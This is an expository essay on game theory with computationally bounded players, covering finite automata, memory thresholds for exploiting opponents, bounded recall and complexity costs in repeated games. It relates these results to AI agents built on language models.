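# Modelling computationally bounded opponents when AI agents reason about other AI agents

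## Knowing the rules without knowing the consequences

Most game theory assumes players who can work out everything that follows from the rules. A bounded player knows the rules but can't do enough computation to derive all their consequences. Chess is the standard example. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules fit on a few pages. Those rules determine whether White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw, but nobody knows which is true.

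This result is usually credited to Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, compared the paper with modern accounts of it and found that the three-way result was a minor matter for him. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He concluded that the player never needs more moves than the game has positions, but his argument had a gap because he assumed that Black would reply in the same way whenever a position recurred. László Kalmár closed the gap in a paper of 1928–29 and also stated the three-way result clearly. Hamkins (2025), in *The fundamental theorem of finite games*, notes that "chess is a draw" could mean only that neither side can force a win, or that each side has a method that secures at least a draw against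 every reply. The three-way result shows that in a finite game with nothing hidden, the weaker statement implies the stronger one.

The theorem does not supply the method. In principle, a player could follow every line of play to its end, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work back to the first move. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that this would mean comparing some 10^120 lines. A computer that checked 10^18 lines a second would need 10^102 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A proof could skip many of those lines, but the complete tables of perfect play that programmers have built cover endgames with up to seven pieces, while the game starts with thirty-two.

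### Missing information and missing computation

A poker player who cannot see the opponent's cards is missing information that someone who had seen them could supply. A chess player has all the relevant information from the board and the rules, but still has to work out the right move. As Simon and Schaeffer (1992) wrote in *The game of chess*, "Difficulty in chess is computational difficulty."

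In game theory's well-developed treatment of hidden cards, the player gives each possible hand a probability and picks the move with the best average result. This treatment does not carry over to chess, because standard probabilities have to respect logic. If White can force a win, that follows from the rules, so a reasoner who is certain of the rules must also be certain of the win. The reasoner cannot give White a 60 per cent probability of having a forced win, although a sensible human player might.

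Standard game theory leaves out computation because of how it defines "rational". Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked in psychology and early artificial intelligence, called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the actor's goal under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists mostly studied the substantive kind. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon gives the example of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Once the prices and requirements are fixed, the answer is the same whoever calculates it and however they do so. An omniscient being would know it immediately. Standard game theory in effect assumes players of that sort, so it ignores the effort of calculating. This simplification is reasonable for small games but not for chess, which is hard only because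 of the calculation it requires.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing the all-knowing economic actor with one whose choices fit "the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have, an idea now called bounded rationality. Of these two limits, only the second matters for bounded players as defined here. One of Simon's simplifications was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and stop searching once a satisfactory one is in reach. Someone selling a house can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without estimating every offer that might come later. Similarly, although each chess position is objectively won, lost or drawn, a player may see it only as "clearly won", "won or drawn", or unclear, and can search for a move that leads to clearly won positions whatever the reply. Simon tried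 this on two middle-game positions and needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations, while sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal ones. This rough trial measured the work saved and did not test whether he chose the best moves. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory move exists.

Only some departures from perfect play count as bounded rationality in this sense. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, insists that a model has to specify the reasoning procedure that produces the departure, and calls a model without one a bad model. This requirement is useful for forecasting because we can use a stated procedure to predict which mistakes the weaker player will make, and we can predict very little from knowing only that they make mistakes.

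### Two small games

The models of bounded players are easiest to compare on games small enough to solve by hand. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a complete plan that names a move for every situation the player could face. This game has only one situation, so "defect" is a full strategy. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 3 and cooperating gives 2; against a defector, defecting gives 0 and cooperating gives −1. Defecting is therefore the best response in both cases. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the rest.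 The only one in this game is for both players to defect, which gives each of them 0, while both cooperating would give each of them 2.

In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

This is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because whoever is losing would do better to switch. The players therefore need mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability *p*. Their average payoff is 2*p* − 1 if the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2*p* if the opponent shows tails. One of these is negative unless *p* is one half, in which case both are 0. The highest average payoff a player can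 guarantee by randomising is called the value of the game. Here it is 0, which a player can guarantee by tossing the coin fairly.

Without randomising, the row player in matching pennies can guarantee only −1, the pure maxmin, because whichever side it chooses, the opponent may show the other. A player who randomises also gets −1 if the opponent can predict the random choices. Unpredictable randomising guarantees 0, so unpredictability is worth 1 in this game. It is worth nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting guarantees 0, randomising cannot raise that guarantee, and a defector loses nothing if the opponent predicts the move.

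### What repetition does to the number of strategies

In a repeated game, the players play the same one-round game many times and can see all past moves. A strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on the moves so far. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one well-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Over ten rounds, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which earns 21 in total. Cooperating throughout earns 20, and defecting throughout earns 3.

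Finding that best response took a few lines of arithmetic because tit for tat is so simple. The full set of strategies is another matter. Before round *t* the opponent has made *t* − 1 moves with two options each, so there are 2^(*t*−1) possible histories of the opponent's play. Over *T* rounds the histories add up to 2^*T* − 1. A strategy assigns one of two moves to each of them, which gives

2^(2^*T* − 1) pure strategies.

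A pure strategy is one that doesn't randomise. Ignoring what a strategy prescribes after moves that it rules out itself, a player has 2 pure strategies for one round, 8 for two, 128 for three and about two billion for five. For ten rounds, the number has 308 digits. This growth is called double-exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a hundred rounds, writing the number down would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. Yet the definition of Nash equilibrium compares each player's strategy with all of these alternatives.

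Backward induction, which solves a game from its end, sometimes makes the comparison unnecessary. In round ten of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, there are no later rounds to affect, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so nothing they do there affects round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. This argument requires that both players know which round is last and that each trusts the other to reason in the same way. The conclusion holds even without that trust. Suppose a pair of fixed strategies is in equilibrium and somebody cooperates in at least one round. In the last such round, a player who cooperates would gain at least 1 by defecting. That player could then defect in every later round and get no less than the 0 it was getting anyway, so the pair was not in equilibrium. Neyman notes that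 every equilibrium of the finitely repeated game, including those with mixed strategies, leads to constant defection, yet people in experiments do cooperate. Even a very generous limit on the complexity of strategies can remove this discrepancy, as the theory of players as finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) will make precise.

If the game has no last round, theory has the opposite problem and permits almost any outcome. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s well before any of them published it, covers games that go on for ever. In Rubinstein's version, for players who care about their long-run average payoff, any mixture of the four outcomes can arise in a Nash equilibrium, provided each player averages at least what it could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that guarantee is 0. The players settle on a pattern of play, and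 each threatens to defect for ever if the other departs from it. The pattern may be steady cooperation, which gives each player an average of 2. It may also be unequal. If mutual cooperation alternates with rounds in which one player defects on a cooperating partner, the averages are 2.5 and 0.5, and the disadvantaged player still does better than the 0 it would get under permanent mutual defection. If the players are impatient, so that a payoff in the next round counts for only δ times a payoff now, they must also be patient enough for the threat to work. Steady cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − δ) and a single defection followed by punishment is worth 3, so the threat deters defection when δ is at least one third. The theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria the players will reach. Taking account of limits on what they can compute is one possible way to reduce the number.

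### Where compute runs short

A player can lack the compute to carry out a strategy, to find a good one, or to predict the opponent. A player may face only one of these limits.

Carrying out a strategy takes memory and sometimes randomness. Tit for tat needs a memory of one move. A plan that reacts differently to each sequence of the opponent's last fifty moves has to distinguish 2^50 cases, about a thousand trillion. In matching pennies the best plan is obviously to flip a fair coin, but a player with no source of randomness has to imitate the coin with a rule, which an opponent with more compute may work out.

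The difficulty in chess is finding a strategy. A forced win in twenty moves may be easy to play once someone has pointed it out, but too hard for a player to find alone. Simon uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The number of routes is finite, so checking them all would find the shortest, but no computer could finish the search for a long list.

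Prediction matters whenever the best response depends on what the other player will do. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever the other player does, but over ten rounds the best strategy depends on the opponent. Cooperating at the start is right against tit for tat but loses points against someone who always defects. Simon saw the same problem in markets with only a few sellers, where no firm can choose its output without assuming something about its rivals. The nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot assumed that each firm takes its rivals' current output as fixed, which makes prediction easy but often wrong. The computation can grow quickly when the opponent is also predicting, because a forecast of its move then has to include its forecast of one's own.

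Each of the main models of bounded players limits some of these abilities and leaves the others perfect. Automaton models restrict the strategies a player can carry out, but usually let it choose the best automaton with unlimited skill. Models with a complexity cost reduce a player's payoff according to the size or running time of its strategy, which also discourages elaborate plans. Limited-lookahead models let a player search only a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes it worse at finding good moves. Level-k models, in which players stop after a few steps of reasoning about each other, limit prediction but assume that everyone calculates a best response to their forecast without error. A model can therefore fit an agent well in one game and badly in another, depending on which ability the game tests.

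For AI agents built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text), compute has at least four components. Model size is the number of adjustable values in the model. Reasoning length is how much intermediate working the agent writes before choosing a move. Memory is how much of the past it can hold or look up, and the number of attempts is how many candidate answers it can produce before choosing one. Memory matters most for carrying out a strategy, while longer reasoning and more attempts help mainly with finding one. Prediction can draw on all four. An agent may have more of one component than its opponent and less of another. For example, a small model with a complete log of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can follow the rule "defect for good once the opponent has defected twice". A much larger model with access to only the last three rounds cannot, because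 it can't tell whether a defection in those rounds is the opponent's first or second.

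## Players as finite automata: when extra memory pays

To follow the rule "defect for good once the opponent has defected twice", a player only has to know whether the opponent has defected never, once, or at least twice. The rule needs no more memory than that, however long the game lasts. In 1981 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed using finite automata to separate simple strategies from complicated ones on this basis. A finite automaton has four parts:

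- a finite set of states *M*;
- an initial state *q*₁;
- an action function *f*, which assigns a move to each state;
- a transition function *g*, which gives the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move.

The machine plays *f*(*q*₁) in the first round. If the opponent plays *b*₁, the machine moves to state *q*₂ = *g*(*q*₁, *b*₁) and plays *f*(*q*₂) in the second round, and so on. The size of a machine is its number of states, and the complexity of a strategy is the size of the smallest machine that can play it.

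In the prisoner's dilemma, always-cooperate needs only one state, in which it cooperates and stays whatever the opponent does. Tit for tat needs two states. It starts in a cooperating state, moves to a defecting state whenever the opponent defects, and returns whenever the opponent cooperates. The grim strategy, which punishes a single defection forever, has the same two states but never leaves the defecting one. Neyman shows that the smallest machine for a strategy has one state for each distinct plan the strategy can prescribe for the rest of the game. Tit for tat has two such plans, which are to cooperate now or to defect now, and in both cases to copy the opponent's previous move from then on.

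Any two automata that play each other for long enough end up in a cycle. Their current states fix both moves and therefore both next states. Machines with *m*₁ and *m*₂ states have only *m*₁ × *m*₂ pairs of states, so some pair must recur, and from then on the play repeats. For example, if tit for tat meets a version of itself that starts by defecting, the two take turns defecting, and each alternates between payoffs of 3 and −1, an average of 1. In an endless game, only the cycle affects the long-run average.

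### Cooperation between machines that cannot count to the end

Backward induction starts from the incentive to defect in the last round, but a machine with too few states cannot defect in that round alone. In a ten-round game, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Tit for tat cooperates throughout, so its moves don't indicate which round it is, and the other machine has to count rounds with its own states. This takes nine cooperating states and one defecting state. A nine-state machine that cooperates for nine rounds has no state left for defecting, so it also cooperates in the tenth. Defecting from round nine instead would earn only 19, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout. Two tit-for-tat machines are therefore in equilibrium if neither player may use more than nine states. In general, according to *Rationality and Complexity*,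 a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, tit for tat is an equilibrium of the *T*-round game whenever the machines must have at least two states and fewer than *T*.

Limiting one player's memory is enough to sustain cooperation in all but the last round. Suppose the first player uses a tit-for-tat machine, and the second, whose memory is unlimited, plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. The second player's strategy is the best response to tit for tat, and the first player earns 17. The first player would earn 19 by defecting from round nine, but a machine needs nine states to do that, and no machine with eight or fewer earns more than 17. So this pair of strategies is an equilibrium if the first player is limited to between two and eight states.

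These examples depend on machines with fewer states than the game has rounds. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) allows far larger ones. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both machines' size limits lie between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/*k* of that from steady cooperation. For *k* = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range runs from ten states to a billion, although the theorem does not establish whether 1,000 rounds is enough. The equilibrium uses mixed strategies, so each player draws a machine at random before play begins.

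A machine with a million states can easily count to 1,000, so the equilibrium has to fill its memory with something else. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a construction that does this. According to the University of Illinois slides, each player opens with a random sequence of *d* moves, its "business card", and the players spend the next *d* rounds evening out their scores. They then cooperate for a stretch, each play back a sequence that combines the two cards, and repeat this loop until the game ends. Any mistake triggers permanent defection.

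A numerical example shows why this works. If each card has 14 moves, the opponent might play any of 2^14 = 16,384 cards. If the loop lasts 60 rounds, a machine that remembers the card throughout needs 16,384 × 60, or about 980,000, states for the loop alone. Suppose the size limit leaves just enough room for this. To defect in round 1,000 against one particular card, the machine would need about 940 more states, which it could get only by forgetting about 16 other cards. It would gain one point if it met the first card, but lose most of the game's earnings if it met any of the other 16.

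The card only has to grow with the logarithm of the machine's size, so exchanging cards takes a negligible part of a long game unless the machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds. *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) extended the result to other two-player games and required only one of the two machines to be smaller than exponential. As the game gets longer, the set of equilibrium payoffs then approaches the full set that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, which includes the payoffs from permanent defection. Limited memory thus makes cooperation possible in a finite game but does not guarantee it. To narrow the set, theorists also penalize players for each state their machines use, as Rubinstein (1986) did in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

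In a *T*-round prisoner's dilemma, a machine with one state for each of the 2^*T* − 1 possible histories of the opponent's play (1,023 for ten rounds) can carry out any strategy. If players can use machines this large, the size limit has no effect, and constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, as it is for unbounded players.

Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that automaton models usually get cooperation by "exhausting" the machine with a complicated pattern, and that this cooperation would collapse if players sometimes made mistakes. This is a fair criticism of the business-card construction, where one wrong move ends cooperation permanently. The tit-for-tat equilibrium does not fill either player's memory, but it is also fragile, because a single mistaken defection starts the alternating cycle, with an average payoff of 1.

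### How much larger a machine must be to win

In the early 1950s, engineers working on SEAC, an early American computer, had it play noughts and crosses. The mathematician Alan Hoffman wondered how game theorists would view a fair game that became unfair because the programs limited the players. Conversations with him in 1983 led Neyman to ask how much larger one player's machine must be to gain an advantage, and his student Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out the answer.

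*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991; journal version 1993) considers an endlessly repeated zero-sum game. The weaker player's machine has *n* states, the stronger player's has *m*(*n*), and each player draws a machine at random without showing it to the other. If *m*(*n*) is subexponential, meaning that ln *m*(*n*)/*n* goes to zero as *n* grows, the weaker player's guaranteed average payoff approaches the value of the one-round game. Every power of *n* is subexponential, so in the limit, having *n*² or even *n*^100 states gives the stronger player no advantage over an opponent with *n*.

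In the proof for matching pennies, the weaker player tosses a coin *n* times, writes down the results and plays that list over and over. This takes *n* states, one for each place in the list, and the machine ignores the opponent's moves. At the start of a repetition, the opponent's machine is in one of its *m* states. From any given state, its next move depends only on the part of the list it has played against since then, which carries no information about the next toss, so each guess is right half the time. The weaker player's total over *n* rounds therefore behaves like a sum of fair bets. The chance that its average falls below −*ε* is at most e^(−*ε*²*n*/2), and the chance that this happens from at least one of the *m* starting states is at most *m* times as large. When *m* is subexponential in *n*, this bound shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so almost every list keeps the weaker player's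 average at or above −*ε* against that opponent in every repetition.

Suppose the weaker machine has 10,000 states and the stronger has a trillion. For *ε* = 0.1, the bound is 10^12 × e^(−50), or about two in ten billion. A weaker player that draws its list at random is therefore almost certain to average at least −0.1 forever.

Conversely, a sufficiently large advantage is decisive. Let |*A*| be the number of moves available to the weaker player. Neyman shows that if the stronger machine has at least e^(*Kn*) states, for some constant *K* greater than ln|*A*|, the weaker player's guaranteed average falls to the pure maxmin. In matching pennies, |*A*| is 2 and the pure maxmin is −1, so the stronger player wins almost every round.

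The proof builds a machine for the stronger player whose states form many rows of *n*. Each row contains a random guess at the weaker player's next *n* moves, and the machine plays the best reply to each guessed move. If a guess is wrong, the machine goes on to the next row. In matching pennies, all *n* guesses in a row are right with probability 1/2^*n*. When that happens, the weaker machine, which has only *n* states, must have returned to a state it was in earlier in the row. The stronger machine then jumps back to a randomly chosen place in its own row. With probability at least 1/*n*, this is where the weaker machine's loop began, and the two machines then repeat a cycle in which the stronger player wins every round.

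Each row therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(*n*·2^*n*), so a constant multiple of *n*·2^*n* rows makes success likely. With *n* states per row, that is a constant multiple of *n*²·2^*n* states. The value of *n*²·2^*n* is about 100,000 for *n* = 10 and about 420 million for *n* = 20. Using five times that many states brings the chance of failure below 1 per cent.

This machine contains random choices, but a suitable fixed machine can do the same job. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, which studies matching pennies under another name, Makarov (2020) proved that a single machine beats every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds if its number of states is 2^*n* times a suitable power of *n*. In Ben-Porath's proof, the stronger machine tests the *n*^(2*n*+1)·2^*n* possible opponents one by one, which is about 10^24 opponents for *n* = 10. Makarov reduced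 the number of possibilities to test by noting that, to win every round, the stronger machine needs to know only how the weaker one behaves while it keeps losing. Machines with exactly ten states have at most 20,480 such patterns of behaviour.

Any fixed machine needs at least about 2^*n* states to beat a weaker player that may be repeating any list of *n* moves. There are about 2^*n*/*n* such lists if those that differ only in where they start count as one, and the machine needs a separate loop of at least *n* states for each.

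### Between the two thresholds

Ben-Porath's theorem covers subexponential advantages, and the converse covers those above |*A*|^*n*. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, located the upper threshold exactly. To be sure of predicting the weaker player well enough in any game, the stronger machine needs roughly *c*^*n* states, where *c* is the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. A stronger player with two replies needs to know only which reply to make, even if the weaker player has ten moves. In matching pennies the threshold is 2^*n*, but the payoff does not jump there, because a machine with 1.999^*n* states already holds the weaker player close to −1.

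The outcome for sizes further below 2^*n* is an open problem in general, but it is known for the case where the weaker player ignores the opponent's moves, as in Ben-Porath's proof. *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* (Neyman, 2006) gives a formula for that case. If the stronger machine has 2^(*θn*) states, it can correlate its moves with the weaker player's in any way, provided that one player's move reveals on average at most *θ* bits about the other's. In matching pennies, the share *q* of rounds that the stronger player wins then satisfies 1 − *H*(*q*) = *θ*, where *H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). Solving this for a few sizes gives the following limits for large *n*.

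| Stronger machine's size | Rounds it wins | Weaker player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Subexponential in *n* | 50% | 0 |
| 2^(0.1*n*) | 68% | −0.37 |
| 2^(0.5*n*) | 89% | −0.78 |
| 2^*n* | 100% | −1 |

A weaker player who also reacts to the opponent has more strategies to choose from, so it can do at least this well. Even so, the exponential threshold looks less reassuring after seeing the table than it does from the theorem alone. The stronger player needs exponentially more memory to gain anything lasting, but even a small exponent is enough for it to win two rounds in three.

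The threshold grows exponentially with the player's memory in bits. A machine with *m* states has log₂ *m* bits of working memory, so a player with *b* bits has 2^*b* states, and an opponent needs about 2^*b* bits to predict it fully. The opponent needs about 1,024 bits (128 bytes) against a 10-bit player, about 134 megabytes against a 30-bit player, and about 2.3 million terabytes against a 64-bit player.

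These figures understate how much memory the weaker player needs, because counting states leaves out the size of the action function. In Ben-Porath's proof, the weaker machine has a random list of *n* moves built into its action function and uses its working memory only to track its position in the list. The opponent has to learn the list during play and hold it in working memory. A player with 64 bits of working memory is therefore safe from an enormous opponent only if it can also store an enormous random list.

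### Secrecy, fresh randomness and time

Everything so far assumes that the weaker player draws its machine at random and keeps the draw secret. If the stronger player knows the machine, it needs no more memory than the weaker player. Ben-Porath shows that it can build a copy with *n* states that follows the original from state to state and plays the winning reply in each. The same idea gives a best response in any repeated game with long-run average payoffs, because a known machine's future play depends only on its current state and the opponent's later moves, so *n* states are enough to store the best move for each state. If the stronger player knows everything except the initial state, Makarov shows that *n*² states are enough in matching pennies. In that game, keeping the draw secret raises the memory needed for near-perfect prediction from *n* states to about 2^*n*.

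The machines in these theorems also cannot toss coins during play. If they could, a one-state machine that tossed a fair coin in every round would guarantee 0 in matching pennies against an opponent of any size. Neyman calls the zero-sum theory of coin-tossing machines trivial for this reason. The exponential threshold therefore matters for players who must prepare their randomness in advance. A program with a random number generator that its opponent cannot observe needs little memory in a game like this.

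Randomness prepared in advance also lasts only a limited time. Neyman's version of the guessing machine may need a multiple of *n*³·2^*n* rounds, which is about a million for *n* = 10 and over eight billion for *n* = 20. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) showed that an opponent with unlimited memory can hold an *n*-state machine to its pure maxmin much sooner, once the number of rounds is far greater than *n* log *n*.

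The reason is that the draw contains little randomness. Neyman and Okada (2000) also studied players with a limited supply of randomness, measured in bits (one bit is one fair coin toss). Applied to matching pennies, their result implies that a player with *γ* bits per round can secure an average of *γ* − 1 against an unrestricted opponent, by tossing a coin in a share *γ* of the rounds and losing the rest. Drawing one of the 10^24 ten-state machines uses at most about 80 bits, and the player draws only once. Over 8,000 rounds, that is a hundredth of a bit per round, which secures an average of no more than about −0.99.

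These models put no limit on the computation used to find a strategy. Ben-Porath suggests thinking of players with unlimited abilities who have to act through limited devices. The 420-million-state machine for *n* = 20 would fit easily on an ordinary computer, but the theorem's players can also compare every machine below the size limit and pick the best mixture. A real agent may have enough memory to run the machine that would exploit its opponent and still fail to find it. Learning an unknown machine from its play is a separate problem. The choice to measure size in states matters less, because Ben-Porath proves that a polynomial advantage is also worthless in the limit under other measures of complexity, as long as converting between them and the number of states does not increase the sizes too much.

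### Remembering only the latest rounds

An automaton can remember one old fact for ever while forgetting everything since, whereas a player with bounded recall sees only the last *n* rounds. Ben-Porath gives an example of a simple strategy that no player with bounded recall can follow. The player punishes the opponent for ever if it defects in the very first round, but forgives any later defection as soon as the opponent cooperates again. An automaton needs only a handful of states for this, but a player with bounded recall eventually can no longer see the first round. Bounded recall better describes a language-model agent that sees only the latest part of a long transcript, while an agent that writes and keeps its own notes is more like an automaton.

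In zero-sum games, the two models give much the same result. Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a player who recalls *n* rounds can still secure nearly the value of the game unless the opponent's recall is exponential in *n*. In Neyman's version of the proof, the weaker player follows a random list much longer than its recall, which is possible because the last *n* moves almost always identify its place in the list. With a list of a million coin tosses, the chance that any stretch of 60 moves occurs twice is less than one in a million. A player who recalls 60 rounds can therefore follow the list, and a list that long keeps an opponent who recalls 1,000 rounds close to an even score. Neyman and Okada later found that if recall may grow during the game, recalling a constant multiple of log *t* rounds at round *t* is enough to secure the value against an opponent who remembers everything.

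With three or more players, a much smaller advantage in memory can help. Neyman gives a three-player game in which two opponents who randomise independently cannot push the third player's average payoff below 5, but can push it down to 4 if they coordinate their moves. This would normally require a shared source of randomness that the third player cannot see. Extra memory can replace it, because a long fixed pattern looks random to a machine that is too small to follow it. If the third player's machine has *m* states, its opponents' machines only have to be much larger than *m* log *m*, which is far less than exponential. *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) examines the same kind of coordination under bounded recall and shows when a longer recall protects the third player from it.

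## Putting a price on complexity: from counting states to costing computation

The size limits in the automaton models let a player use any number of states up to the limit without penalty. A player allowed nine states can keep one for punishing defectors even if it never needs it. If complexity has a price, every state counts against the player, so it does better to drop any state that doesn't affect its payoff from the game. A size limit can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because it stops the players from counting to the last round, whereas a price on states undermines cooperation in an infinitely repeated one because it gives players a reason to drop the states they would use for punishment.

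A model can also fix the complexity of a strategy in advance. In *Will AI Trade?* (2025), each AI trader must play a sequence of moves that repeats with a set period, and it cannot save on complexity by switching to a simpler one.

The best-known model that puts a price on complexity is the machine game Rubinstein published in 1986. Each player picks an automaton to play an endlessly repeated game, and cares first about its long-run average payoff and second about its number of states. Such a player would add a million states to gain a thousandth of a point, but would pick the smaller of two machines with the same average payoff. Economists call this ranking lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. Rubinstein interprets the preference for smaller machines as the effect of a tiny maintenance fee, which the player pays every round for each state, however rarely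 the machine uses it.

### How the punishment disappears

Take two grim machines, which punish a single defection for ever, in the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. They cooperate throughout and average 2 each. Neither player can raise its average, so without a fee this is an equilibrium. With the fee, it unravels in a few steps:

1. Neither machine ever enters its punishing state. Player 1 deletes it, which leaves the one-state machine that always cooperates. Its average is still 2.
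2. Player 2 now faces an opponent who never punishes. It switches to the one-state machine that always defects and averages 3.
3. Player 1 averages −1 against this machine, so it switches to permanent defection as well and gets 0.
4. Both players now defect with one state each, and neither can gain or save anything.

Tit for tat fails in the same way. When two tit-for-tat machines play each other, neither ever reaches its defecting state, so a player can earn the same average of 2 with one fewer state by always cooperating.

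More elaborate machines don't help. If two machines of any design settle into permanent mutual cooperation, each player could from then on earn the same 2 with the one-state machine that always cooperates, so players who want to save states will both switch to it. But the best response to that machine is to defect, so the original pair was not stable.

This argument assumes that players can replace their machines during the game, after cooperation has begun. Rubinstein builds that assumption into his definition of a solution as a pair of machines that neither player would want to change at any round. He supports it by noting that organisations and human abilities also tend to decay when unused.

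### The payoffs that survive

Apart from permanent defection, the only solutions in the 1986 model are those in which the players take turns exploiting each other. In some rounds player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and in the others they swap roles. If player 1 defects in a share *α* of the rounds, the average payoffs are 4*α* − 1 for player 1 and 3 − 4*α* for player 2. Both must be above 0, so *α* lies between one quarter and three quarters. The two averages add up to 2, half the total under full cooperation.

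In a later account of the model, Rubinstein describes a pair of machines of this kind, which he calls Give and Take. In the Take state, a machine defects and moves on only if the opponent cooperates. In the Give state, it cooperates and then returns to Take regardless of what the opponent does. One player starts in Take and the other in Give, so they alternate and average 1 each. If one player refuses to give, the other stays in Take and keeps defecting. This threat needs no extra state, because each player already uses Take every other round. With a single state, a player would average 0 against this opponent by always defecting, or 0.5 by always cooperating.

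Rubinstein proves that, in a solution, whenever one player changes its move the other does too. In the prisoner's dilemma, this restricts the players to one diagonal of the payoff table. They can combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or combine the two kinds of exploitation, but they can't mix outcomes from the two diagonals. Suppose, for example, that they alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, for average payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5. Player 2 cooperates in every round, so it needs two cooperating states only to keep track of which kind of round it is in. Player 1's moves already show that, so player 2 can merge the two states and earn the same average. The merged state can't distinguish a defection in the agreed round from one in the wrong round, so player 1 can then defect in every round.

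Patterns that mix mutual cooperation and mutual defection fail for a different reason. Since neither player keeps idle states, a machine can punish a defection only by moving to another point in its regular cycle. If the players alternate between cooperating and defecting together, they average 1. A player who defects in a cooperative round gets 3 instead of 2, and the worst that can follow is a round of mutual defection, which was due next anyway. In longer cycles too, the worst point always comes directly after a round of mutual cooperation, so a player who defects in that round gains 1 and cannot end up at a worse point than the one already due.

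### Showing the punishment at the start

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, used the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses a machine once, before the game begins. This makes cooperation possible again, because a player will keep a punishing state that its machine has to use at least once.

The smallest example has two states, Showoff and Cooperative. The machine starts in Showoff, where it defects, and it moves to Cooperative only if the opponent defects too. In Cooperative it cooperates, and it returns to Showoff only if the opponent defects. Two such machines defect in the first round and then cooperate forever, so each averages 2. If one player deletes Showoff, their machine always cooperates, so the opponent's machine stays in Showoff and defects in every round, and the player averages −1. A player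 who always defects alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. No one-state machine does as well as the original, so both players keep their two states. Neither player needs Showoff after the first round, which is why the 1986 definition rules this pair out.

Rubinstein and Abreu also found that the two machines in an equilibrium must have the same number of states, because a best response to a known machine never needs more states than that machine has. For the prisoner's dilemma, they showed that the equilibrium payoffs form a cross, with one line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and the other from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Without the fee, the folk theorem allows the whole area with corners at (0, 0), (2⅔, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2⅔). Any fee, however small, shrinks this area to the two lines, a change that Rubinstein and Abreu call a "striking discontinuity".

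### When the price is more than a tie-break

In these results, the penalty for complexity only breaks ties. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) instead defined a player's utility as its average payoff minus *c* times the number of states in its machine. They also let the players choose their machines at random. As *c* shrinks towards zero, the folk theorem returns, so the players can reach any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than the level its opponent could hold it to by repeating one fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma, that level is 0.

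The construction for the prisoner's dilemma depends on a whole number *k*. Both players first defect for *k*³ rounds, which keeps the punishment in use, as Showoff does. For about the next 2*k*² rounds, they alternate between blocks of mutual cooperation and blocks of mutual defection. They then repeat a short cycle chosen for its average payoffs. For example, the cycle can have one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates. Player 1 then averages 1/6 and player 2 averages 13/6, a pair of payoffs that lies off the cross.

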